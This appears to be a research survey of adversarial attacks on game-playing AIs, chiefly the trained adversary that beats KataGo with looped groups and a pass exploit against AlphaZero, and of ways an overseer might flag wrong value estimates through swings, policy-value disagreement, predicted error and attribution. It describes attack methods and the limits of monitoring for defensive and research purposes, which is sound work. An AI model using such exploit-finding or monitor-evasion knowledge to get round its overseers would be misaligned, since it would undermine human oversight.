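In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) adapted AlphaZero's training method to train a program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. An ordinary tree search models the opponent as choosing moves much as the searching program does. The adversary's search instead ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find moves that a good player would punish but KataGo would not. This required the ability to run the network on any position, but not access to its weights.

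An untrained adversary would lose every game to a strong version of KataGo and learn little, so Wang and colleagues began training it against an early version. They switched to later versions as the adversary's win rate rose, and then gave KataGo more and more search. Training the final adversary used about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The first weakness they found concerned the end of the game. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained on, a player can lose territory by leaving enemy stones inside it. The adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while such stones remained. In 250 games, KataGo's value head always gave KataGo more than a 99.5% chance of winning after its last move, but KataGo won only three. It predicted an average lead of about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by about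 86. The adversary's own value head, which had trained on games like these, gave the adversary a 98.6% chance of winning, and the adversary won 98.8% of the games. A network can therefore evaluate these positions well, and Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because such positions were rare in its self-play games.

A fixed rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. It also beat the unpatched KataGo:

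| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it, and in online games against the public it settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It beats KataGo because it has learned to exploit one thing that KataGo gets wrong.

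### A group that forms a loop

Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The adversary first places a small group where KataGo will surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring at once.

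KataGo could escape by first capturing the small group inside the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) calls this trivial for a human, because the inner group has few liberties and cannot defend itself.

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the program misjudges these rings because it counts the same liberties several times. Its network passes information about liberties from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, that information may keep circulating without the network detecting that it has returned to where it started. The network would then overcount the group's liberties and rate it as very safe.

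Wang and colleagues found evidence that the loop itself causes the error. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of one stone breaks the loop. The change alters the score by at most one point and doesn't affect which groups live or which next moves are best, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently. A few channels in layer 26 respond strongly to the change, and the same channels differ between the original KataGo and a version trained to resist the attack. When the loop was already broken and the team changed another irrelevant stone, these channels did not respond unusually. The team did not copy activations from one position to the other, so the channels may reflect the error without causing it.

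People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot on the KGS server. According to *Human games*, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the one loss, Pelrine also captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a top human would almost never lose to anyone. The same method beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

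### KataGo's estimate in two lost games

*Game analysis*, which the same team published, includes Pelrine's account of a typical loss. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's win estimate passed 90% by move 9. That was reasonable because a strong human in the same position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20 the adversary began building its small inner group, and at move 74 it began the encirclement, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo had simple ways to save its ring, and Pelrine thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found them. After that, KataGo could no longer save the ring, and it lost the game.

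In another published game, KataGo's estimate swung from one extreme to the other before the adversary captured the ring at move 273:

| Move | KataGo's win estimate |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The limit on how much a calibrated estimate can move shows how abnormal this is. If the extreme readings are taken as exactly 1% and 99%, the squared changes add up to

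0.90² + 4 × 0.98² ≈ 4.65.

If an estimate starts at 91% and is calibrated, its squared changes over the rest of the game should add up to about 0.08 on average (0.91 × 0.09). The actual total is more than 50 times as large.

The individual swings provide a stricter test. Of all the games in which a calibrated estimate stands at 1%, the player wins only 1%. The player must also win 99% of the games in which the estimate later reaches 99%. So the estimate can climb from 1% to 99% in at most one game in 99. The same limit applies to a fall from 99% to 1%, and a fall from 91% to 1% can happen in at most one game in 11. The chance of all five swings in a row is therefore at most

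1/11 × (1/99)⁴,

or about one in a billion.

Some of the estimates may still have been right. The swings came during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone and must play elsewhere before each recapture. Both sides may have lost and regained a winning position several times. KataGo's estimate would not be calibrated for such play either, since it learned from games between two strong players. An overseer would have good reason to look at the game whether or not the estimates were right.

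Wang and colleagues describe this game as randomly selected, although they plot only the part with the swings. They saw the estimate swing wildly in some of the lost games, but more typically it stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture.

### Whether an alarm would have come in time

When the estimate first collapsed, at move 250, KataGo still had 12 turns before the capture, counting that one. Wang and colleagues examined 25 randomly sampled losses by KataGo with 10 million visits and found that the last move from which it could have won came, on average, 8.4 moves before the capture. If the oscillating game was similar, KataGo could still have saved the ring until about move 265, and an alarm at move 250 would have been useful. This is a rough guess, because a ko fight can change the timing.

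The alarm would also have been easy to dismiss. A single fall from 91% to under 1% looks like an ordinary loss, and four moves later the estimate was back above 99%. An overseer might have taken the recovery as a sign that nothing was wrong, but it was a stronger warning than the fall, because a calibrated estimate can fall from 91% to 1% and then climb to 99% in at most one game in 1,089. By move 254, 19 moves before the capture, the log already contained strong evidence that the estimate could not be trusted in this game.

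Most of the lost games have no such warning. If the estimate collapses one move before the capture, the ring has usually been beyond saving for several moves, and the delay can be much longer. *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which a 2024 version of KataGo made its ring impossible to save at move 198 and lost it at move 233. FAR AI reports that KataGo can still predict a win with high confidence many moves after its position has become hopeless. A reviewer then has to work back from the collapse to the mistake, as in AlphaGo's game 4.

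The opponent's strange play was visible well before KataGo's estimate fell. A flag for moves with a very low prior might have fired repeatedly in the opening. But weak players also make strange moves, and KataGo beats them easily, so the flag would need to distinguish attackers from beginners.

### An agent that was certain of winning until it passed

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) had earlier trained an opponent in a similar way against their own version of AlphaZero. The opponent also won by exploiting the end of the game. It avoided passing until the board was almost full, and when both players then passed, it won under the scoring rules in use. AlphaZero predicted its own victory until the very end.

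The search failed to prevent this at two points. AlphaZero's policy prior for passing was very low, so the search did not explore a pass until late in the game. When it did, the value network rated the position after the pass at 1.0, a certain win, so the search visited it many times. In one case the search later found the problem and lowered the value of passing to 0.23, on a scale where 0 is a loss, but passing already had so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway.

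On the move that lost the game, the raw value was 1.0, which on its own indicated a confident win, but the searched value was 0.23. An overseer comparing the two in the search log would have seen the gap of 77 percentage points and could easily have flagged the failure.

Timbers and colleagues think that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the start of its training, when it still played almost at random, and had since forgotten how to judge them. They also point out that human players would have removed the dead stones before counting and given AlphaZero the win. The example shows that a value estimate can be badly wrong under the rules in use, but it is weaker evidence of a failure to understand Go. The looped groups are stronger evidence of that failure, because KataGo really loses those stones.

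### Stones that should make no difference

The experiment with a single changed stone suggests that an overseer can test a value estimate without waiting for a loss, by altering something that should not matter and checking whether the estimate changes.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, automated the search for positions that Go programs misjudge. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two meaningless stones inside territory that one player already controlled. They used KataGo with 800 simulations as a reference, and the added stones could change its estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. The attack on the estimate succeeded if the tested network's estimate differed from KataGo's by at least 50 points. A separate attack tried to make the program choose a losing move.

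Without search, KataGo's estimate failed this test at least once in essentially every game. In 62% of games, Lan and colleagues could make it wrong by 90 points. Search helped only when there was enough of it, as these results from 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games show:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games with a misled estimate | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lookahead) | 100% | 100% |
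| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

A typical game yielded about 600,000 altered positions, and the attack needed only one that worked, so these percentages do not mean that KataGo misjudges most positions. Wang and colleagues also object that the added stones are unrealistic. The move history makes it look as if KataGo itself had just played a pointless move, which a real opponent could not force it to do.

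After a short look, three amateurs agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of a sample of 100 cases. They could see that the program's new move was wrong every time when it had used no search, but in only 70% of cases when it had, because the mistakes were subtler. A reviewer may therefore need another program's help to confirm an alarm from a program that uses search.

Playing strength did not predict how easily a program's value estimate could be misled. KataGo was by far the strongest of the four programs tested, but Leela Zero's value estimate was harder to mislead. KataGo was, however, the hardest to mislead about which move to play.

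Lan and colleagues traced many of the bad moves to the networks' heavy reliance on the opponent's last move. They gave KataGo's network the same board with the recent moves in a different order and averaged the two policy priors. This reduced the success rate of the two-stone attack on its moves from 100% to 89%, and of the one-stone attack from 84% to 58%. A difference between the network's outputs for the two orders could also serve as a flag, because move order rarely affects who is winning.

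### When more search corrects the estimate

More search corrects a wrong estimate if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. KataGo's network evaluates the game as lost once the ring has been captured. Until then, it may give every position in the search a 99% chance of winning, and averaging thousands of these estimates still gives 99%.

A few extra moves can make a capture much harder for the search to find. Suppose, for illustration, that the adversary needs three more moves to capture the ring, and that KataGo's prior for each is one in ten. While all the values look the same, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors, so about one visit in 1,000 reaches the capture if we ignore KataGo's replies. A search of 4,096 visits reaches it about four times. After the first time, the search starts to rate the adversary's moves more highly and visit them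 more often, so the estimate can correct itself quickly. If the adversary needs five moves, only about one visit in 100,000 reaches the capture, and a search of 4,096 visits will probably miss it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. KataGo ranked a winning move first in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. It had lost these games to an earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits.

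The fully trained adversary had trained against KataGo using up to 131,072 visits per move, and it set deeper traps. In its sampled games, KataGo's last chance to win came 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for the earlier version. Wang and colleagues took the position at the last chance to win from each of five randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost to this adversary with a million visits per move. When they gave KataGo a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five positions.

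More search does help against a different attack, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones, predicting that it can take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a dead enemy group comes back to life. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo had 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,000 visits. The damage always comes within a few moves of the gift, so a somewhat longer search finds it. Against a ring, by contrast, an attacker can play the decisive move almost any number of moves before the capture.

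An overseer could check a program's estimates by searching a sample of positions again with several times as many visits. Tseng and colleagues give an example from a program they built, playing on a small 11×11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Moving one stone to break a loop reduced that estimate to 1.7%, and searching the original board with 2,048 visits reduced it to 6.5%. A second search would have exposed this error, but not the five that remained after a billion visits.

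### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from looped positions. This worked against the original adversary, which had been winning nearly every game. Against a May 2023 version of KataGo, that adversary won about 6% of games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 when KataGo had 1,600 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

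Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, and also tested two other defences. In the first, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the result. In the second, they trained a program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might cause the weakness.

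For each defended program, they trained a new attacker:

| Program attacked | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

All of these attackers used looped groups. The vision transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. They add that a much deeper transformer might still do better.

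The defences made attacks harder and worked well against attacks the program had already seen. Before training the May 2024 version, KataGo's developers added positions from the attack that had won 65% of games. That attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then found a new attack, which used a larger ring and took less than a third of the additional training that the earlier one had needed. To a person, the two rings pose the same simple problem, but KataGo had apparently learned to judge particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea.

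A value estimate can therefore pass every test built from past failures and still be wrong in a slightly different position. The December 2023 version had trained on loops for a full year. In one published game that it lost to the gift attack, its estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24, and it made the decisive gifts at moves 344 and 366.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. That month, the project began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their software could not yet run them. KataGo continued training in 2025, but the win rates above don't measure how those later networks would fare against an attacker trained to beat them.

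*KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) announced a major revision of KataGo's analysis of openings on the 9×9 board. Most lines that the program had considered draws remained draws, but some other variations changed much more. The revisions show that further analysis can still overturn some of KataGo's judgements when no opponent is trying to mislead it. They are not evidence about loops, because the original adversary won only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

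## Checking value estimates against positions with known answers

A trained opponent can show that a win estimate is sometimes badly wrong, but not how often it is wrong when nobody is trying to mislead the program. Solved positions, where an exact method has established the result of perfect play, can help measure that error rate. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses them to judge a network's values and decisions independently of any particular opponent. An overseer can also test a flag on solved positions, because the known results show which decisions were mistakes.

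*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) describes two programs for the board game awari that people had assumed were almost perfect. When researchers solved the game, they found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

### Chess endgames with three to five pieces

Endgame tablebases give the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) used them to test Leela Chess Zero on nine kinds of endgame with three or four pieces. The test included all of the more than 20 million positions in which the choice of move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win counted as correct.

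In a thesis on the same work, Haque (2021) added about 831,000 positions from one five-piece endgame, in which a queen and rook face a queen. The table shows how often the program made a mistake:

| Simulations per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0% | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0% | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

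In the four-piece endgames, search with 1,600 simulations cut the number of mistakes from 47,581 to 89. Without search, the network made more mistakes in positions whose distance from checkmate was rare, even when checkmate was only a few moves away. It may have seen too few such positions in training, though Haque and colleagues did not count how many it saw.

These figures measure moves, and the value estimates behind the moves can be much worse. To play correctly, a program only has to rank a winning move first, even if it rates the win as barely better than a draw. Haque and colleagues give the network's outputs for four difficult positions, on a scale where 0 is a draw and 1 is a win:

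| Winning move | Prior | Value | Drawing move | Prior | Value | Search finds the win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qg1 | 9.7% | 0.35 | Qa1 | 10.7% | 0.01 | After a few simulations |
| Kd3 | 28.4% | 0.85 | Kc3 | 32.3% | 0.91 | At about 12,000 |
| Kb5 | 7.3% | 0.27 | Kd6 | 7.0% | 0.28 | Between 400 and 800 |
| d4 | 35.6% | 0.11 | Kb3 | 34.8% | 0.15 | By 2,700 |

In the last position, White wins by advancing a pawn to d4, but the network rates the resulting position at only 0.11. Seven moves later in the main line, after both sides have promoted a pawn to a queen, it rates White's position above 0.99. A log of that game would show a large value shift long after the decisive move, even though White had been winning all along.

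In the last two positions, the policy prior alone would have chosen the winning move, but a short search replaced it with a drawing move. Haque found a five-piece position where the error persisted through a much longer search. The program chose a winning move with up to 36 simulations, then chose drawing moves until it had run 80,187.

This happens because a long search depends more on the value head than on the prior. These cases were exceptions, since more search reduced total mistakes at every step.

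### Go endgames with an exact solver

Go has no tablebases, but a solver can handle some late positions in which safe stones divide the board into separate small fights. It analyses each fight and works out the best order to play them. Husna and Müller used such a solver to test KataGo on 22 endgame problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*, and on versions they modified to separate the fights more clearly. In every problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game.

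They also made two larger and easier sets. They played out perfect games from nine of the modified problems, which gave 126 positions, and took 371 more from simplified versions of a particularly complex problem. The table shows how often KataGo's stronger network chose a correct move:

| Positions | Number | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
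| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

KataGo then played matches against the solver from positions in the two easier sets. It kept the win in 90.8% of the matches from the perfect games and in every match from the simplified problem. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) gives the 90.8% result as 109 wins in 120 matches. This thesis reports that KataGo had 100 visits per move, while the later paper reports 500.

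The match result is lower than the 98.3% success rate for single moves because one mistake can lose a match. If every move had an independent 98.3% chance of being correct, six moves in a row would all be correct about 90% of the time. The 120 starting positions also come from only nine problems, so a few difficult moments could account for many of the 11 losses.

With more search, the stronger network's results on the difficult problems first improved and then got worse. Some of the decline may be chance, because each set has only 22 problems, so one problem changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and Husna reports that results varied considerably between runs. But a longer search can also replace a good move with a bad one. In the modified version of problem C.11, KataGo found a winning move at P9 after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move at C5. Its win estimates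 were high for both winning and losing moves, so they could not be used to tell them apart.

In problem C.3, the only winning move is K1. KataGo never settled on it, even with more than 200,000 visits, and rated White's chance of winning below 40% after every move it considered. An overseer reading those estimates would have concluded that White was probably losing and had no good move.

The solver also revealed a possible source of false alarms. It can often identify the strongest move, meaning the one that improves the position most, which a strong human would look for. In 345 positions from the simplified problem, KataGo with 100 visits always kept the best achievable result but chose the strongest move only 73.8% of the time. A reviewer who expected the strongest move would have queried about a quarter of its decisions, none of which changed the result.

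### A network whose outputs contradict each other

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero's value estimates on tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every legal position. The agent learned to play optimally, but its value head confidently predicted a loss in some positions that were wins. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In many of them, the policy still chose the winning move.

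AlphaZero's training rewards an accurate policy and an accurate value estimate separately, and nothing requires the two to agree. To measure disagreement, Grupen and colleagues evaluate the position after each legal move and turn the resulting values into probabilities:

q(a) = exp(v(a)) / (sum of exp(v(b)) over all legal moves b).

v(a) is the value estimate after move a, for the player making the move. The disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's probabilities and the value-based probabilities. KataGo's training uses the same measure to compare the search with the prior. Grupen and colleagues take the policy's probabilities from the search's visit counts, which the policy prior is trained to match.

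Suppose there are four legal moves, and the policy puts all its probability on one that wins. The disagreement is then −ln q for that move. If the value head gives that move 1 and the others −1, q is 71% for the winning move and the disagreement is 0.34. If it gives the winning move −1 and the others 1, q falls to 4% and the disagreement rises to 3.1. But if all four moves win and the value head correctly gives each of them 1, the disagreement is still 1.39. The measure therefore counts harmless choices between equally good moves as disagreement, along with real contradictions between the two outputs.

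Grupen and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they had the program sometimes choose its move by the value-based probabilities instead of the search, so that the value head influenced play. Second, they rotated or reflected each training position, or swapped the players' pieces, and added the version whose value estimate differed most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, these changes halved the average disagreement and reduced the share of very large value errors from about 4% of positions to 0.6%.

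For two larger games, the team looked for difficult positions by making AlphaZero play the moves it considered worst. They kept late positions where its value estimate was badly wrong and compared the two training methods on them:

| | Average squared value error, before | After | Disagreement, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Connect Four | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

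The comparison is biased towards the new method because the team chose these positions for AlphaZero's errors on them. Another network would probably do better on them even without improved training. The remaining errors are also large. A squared error of 1.20 corresponds to being off by about 1.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Disagreement as a flag

Checking whether the policy and value head disagree requires neither a known answer nor a change over time, so it could catch a wrong value estimate that stays steady. But it would not show which output was wrong. Sandmann and colleagues found chess puzzles in which the value head was right and the policy wrong, while Grupen and colleagues found many positions where the reverse was true. A reviewer would have to use a longer search or another program to find out which was wrong.

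An overseer could avoid alarms about equally good moves by measuring how much value the policy's top move gives up compared with the value head's top move. Among the four chess positions, this would flag only the first, where the difference is 0.34 but the search corrects the mistake almost immediately. In the second, both outputs rank the same drawing move first, so there is no difference. The differences in the third and fourth are 0.01 and 0.04, too small to stand out. Four positions are too few to estimate how often the flag would work, but a tablebase could supply millions more.

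An overseer could also test a value estimate by rotating the board, a harmless change like the single-stone edits Wang and colleagues made. This would work in Go but not in chess, where pawns move in only one direction.

### A famous problem that programs misjudged

*Igo Hatsuyoron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. Huge groups of stones depend on one another, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later. Nobody has proved the solution, so researchers cannot use the problem to measure a program's error exactly. But people have studied it long enough to recognise when a program misses the main ideas.

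According to a 2019 post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, earlier programs missed them almost completely, including the version of KataGo released that June. The unusual shapes made important moves hard to find, and general knowledge of Go was not precise enough for fights that a single liberty could decide. KataGo's developers then trained it for a week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of its self-play games started from the problem or from variations of it, and the rest were ordinary games. The developers did not tell KataGo which moves people believed were best.

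KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that people had found. One of the strangest, an awkward-looking move called the guzumi, appeared only in the last few days. KataGo also found three new moves in the main line. The best known human analysis had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's new line had White winning by one or two. Early human study supported the new moves but did not settle the question.

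After the training, KataGo's estimates were still far too confident or not confident enough in a few lines, and it needed tens of thousands of simulations to choose some moves reliably. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) still describes attempts to analyse the problem with AlphaZero-like programs as inconclusive.

Shih and colleagues found a smaller weakness in their network's evaluations, using problems that their own solver could solve. In one problem, the network misjudged the positions after the first two moves of two winning lines but evaluated both lines correctly from the third move on. The solver also found a winning first move that was missing from the source book. The book gave a different move as the only answer, so a reviewer relying on it would have marked a correct decision as a mistake.

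Focused training could help an overseer investigate one important position. If training on that position greatly changes the value estimate, the earlier estimate was unreliable. But a week on 28 processors is far too much computation for every flag, and an unchanged estimate could mean that the training did not explore the right moves.

### How KataGo predicts its own error

KataGo also predicts how wrong its value estimate will soon prove, which takes no extra search. Its training first calculates a short-term outcome for each position in its self-play games:

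T = (1 − λ) · (V₀ + λV₁ + λ²V₂ + …).

V₀ is the searched value on the current turn, V₁ the value on the next turn, and so on. On a full-sized board, λ is about 5/6, so the first six values receive about two-thirds of the weight. One output of the network predicts T, and another predicts the squared error of that prediction. Training prevents the second output from altering the first, so the network cannot distort its value predictions to make their errors easier to predict.

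KataGo's search gives less weight to evaluations with a large predicted error. Suppose one evaluation is 0.8 with a predicted error of 0.4, and another is 0.2 with a predicted error of 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.50, but weighting each in inverse proportion to its predicted error gives 0.32, which is closer to the more certain value. KataGo also sets a minimum error so that no single evaluation counts too much. Together with a change to how widely the search explores, this weighting made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous release.

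KataGo's developers also use the predicted error to decide whether a change in value is surprising. They calculate

z = (T − predicted T) / √(predicted squared error)

and train an extra policy output mainly on positions where z is high, meaning that the player did much better than the network expected. This output directs the search towards moves that might lead to such surprises. On the value part of the rule alone, a position with z = 1 gets 18% of full weight, and one with z = 3 gets 99%.

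An overseer could use the same ratio to flag falls as well as rises. Suppose a value estimate drops by 0.30, or 15 percentage points in the chance of winning. If the predicted error was 0.10, the drop is three times the expected size and probably worth examining, but if it was 0.30, the drop is normal. The necessary numbers are available because KataGo's analysis engine reports the network's uncertainty about a position, according to the program's *Releases* page. But calculating T requires waiting several turns, so an overseer who wants an earlier warning would have to use the next one or two values and accept more noise.

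Dividing by the predicted error should reduce false alarms during fights, but it could also hide the mistakes that matter most. AlphaGo's mistake in game 4 against Lee Sedol happened in a complicated fight, where a similar output would probably have predicted a large error and made the later collapse in AlphaGo's value estimate look less unusual. A high predicted error should therefore count as a warning in itself.

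### Positions unlike the training data

A low predicted error is weaker evidence, because the network learns to predict disagreement with its own later searches and is never trained on the result of perfect play. If those searches repeat the same error for the next several turns, T will match the wrong estimate, and a small error will be the correct prediction. This often happens in KataGo's losses to trained opponents, where its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game.

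The error output also learned from self-play, so it may fail in the same unfamiliar positions as the value head. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares an AlphaZero-style Connect Four program with an exact solver. The program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in its own games, but in only 58.9% of 56 positions reached by random moves. Some of the mismatches may have been moves that still won, but more slowly, because the solver's score also depends on how quickly a player wins.

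A learned uncertainty estimate may be unreliable outside its training set, so *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) uses a situation's novelty to put an upper bound on the uncertainty. Novelty is hard to measure in Go because most positions after the opening are new. A useful measure would have to rate a ring of connected stones as unusual even when each part of it looks ordinary.

An overseer could use solved positions to test whether KataGo's predicted error gives any warning of its mistakes. Husna and Müller recorded KataGo's win rates, visits and other search statistics, but did not report its predicted errors. The overseer could run the same problems again and compare the predicted errors where KataGo misjudges the winner with those where it is right. If problem C.3 received as low a predicted error as the problems KataGo solves easily, the predicted error would have given no warning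 of a mistake that KataGo still made after 200,000 visits.

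## Tracing value drops in a video-game agent to what it saw

When KataGo misjudges a position, a longer search may reveal the error but not what on the board misled the network. The cause is easier to find for an agent that plays a video game from images, because people can name the objects on the screen. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced such an agent's value estimate to particular objects and used surprising changes in the estimate to find errors.

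The agent played CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far end while avoiding buzzsaws, moving enemies and pits of lava. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't rely on memorised routes. The agent's network receives one 64 by 64 pixel image at a time, with no memory of earlier images, and outputs a probability for each action and a value estimate. The value estimate helped train the agent but plays no part in choosing actions during a game.

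The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.999. The value estimate is therefore the probability of finishing the level, reduced slightly for the time it will take. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the correct estimate is about 0.90, and it should rise slowly towards 1 as the agent approaches the coin.

### Dividing the estimate among objects

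Attribution gives each part of a network's activity a share of the credit or blame for an output. It measures how much the value estimate depends on each activation, which a concept probe does not.

Hilton and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients on the middle one of five image-processing layers, where they found the clearest responses to objects. Let a be the list of activations in that layer, and let F be the rest of the network, which turns them into a value estimate. The share of activation i is

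aᵢ × (average slope of F with respect to aᵢ as all the activations grow from zero to their actual sizes).

The shares add up to F(a) − F(0), which is the value estimate minus the value the network would give if the whole layer were inactive. We use the average slope because the slope can change between 0 and a. Suppose there is a single activation of 3, and F squares it to give 9. The slope at 3 is 6, which would give a share of 3 × 6 = 18, twice the true total. The average slope between 0 and 3 is 3, which gives the correct share of 3 × 3 = 9.

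F(0) is the same for every image, so subtracting one frame's shares from the next frame's gives shares that add up to the change in value between the two frames. To make the result readable, the team combined the layer's 32 channels into a few features and labelled each from the images that activated it most. One responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

### Real failures and imaginary objects

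The agent failed about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues replayed some of these failures frame by frame, checking which objects raised or lowered the value estimate and what the agent did next. They could usually work out what had gone wrong, and they published three hand-picked examples:

- An enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent moved too far to the right in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for it to avoid a collision.
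- The agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy.
- The platform where the agent was about to land moved out of view below the screen, and the agent didn't move far enough to reach it.

A value-based flag would probably have given no useful warning of the hidden buzzsaw. The network's only input is the current image, so its value estimate could not reflect the buzzsaw until it reappeared, and by then it was too late.

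The team also searched for errors by starting from the value estimate. They scored each action with generalized advantage estimation, which adds up the temporal-difference errors from that step onward:

score = δ₀ + 0.949 δ₁ + 0.949² δ₂ + …

Here δ₀ is the error at the current step, δ₁ the error at the next, and so on. The team then looked at steps with unusually high or low scores.

This search led to two cases in which the network responded to an object that wasn't there. In one, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In the other, it dropped from 94% to 85% for a single frame because the network mistook the agent's crouching character for a buzzsaw. A real buzzsaw was also on the screen, but the attribution showed that the character was the main cause of the drop.

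The score is close to zero on the frame before the imaginary buzzsaw because the drop in value and the recovery almost cancel out (−0.09 + 0.949 × 0.09 ≈ −0.005). On the frame with the error, only the recovery counts, so the score is about +0.09. A reviewer who checked only for actions that turned out badly would have missed this case. Because the score depends on later frames, it suits reviews after the event better than live warnings.

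Neither mistake lasted long enough to affect what the agent did. Both were false alarms about its decisions, but they exposed real faults in the network's vision. Hilton and colleagues don't report how many other high or low scores they checked without finding anything, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Attribution may also be least reliable on the flagged frames. In the frame with the imaginary buzzsaw, most features had both large positive and large negative shares of the attribution, and a significant part belonged to none of the named features. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but suggested that rare frames had little influence on how the method defined its features.

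### Making the agent blind to a hazard

To test their labels, the team edited the network so that later layers ignored one feature, then ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that each version failed, by cause:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
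| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. The other edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, probably because enemies can change direction. The team predicted which failures would increase, so these results are much stronger evidence than a plausible label.

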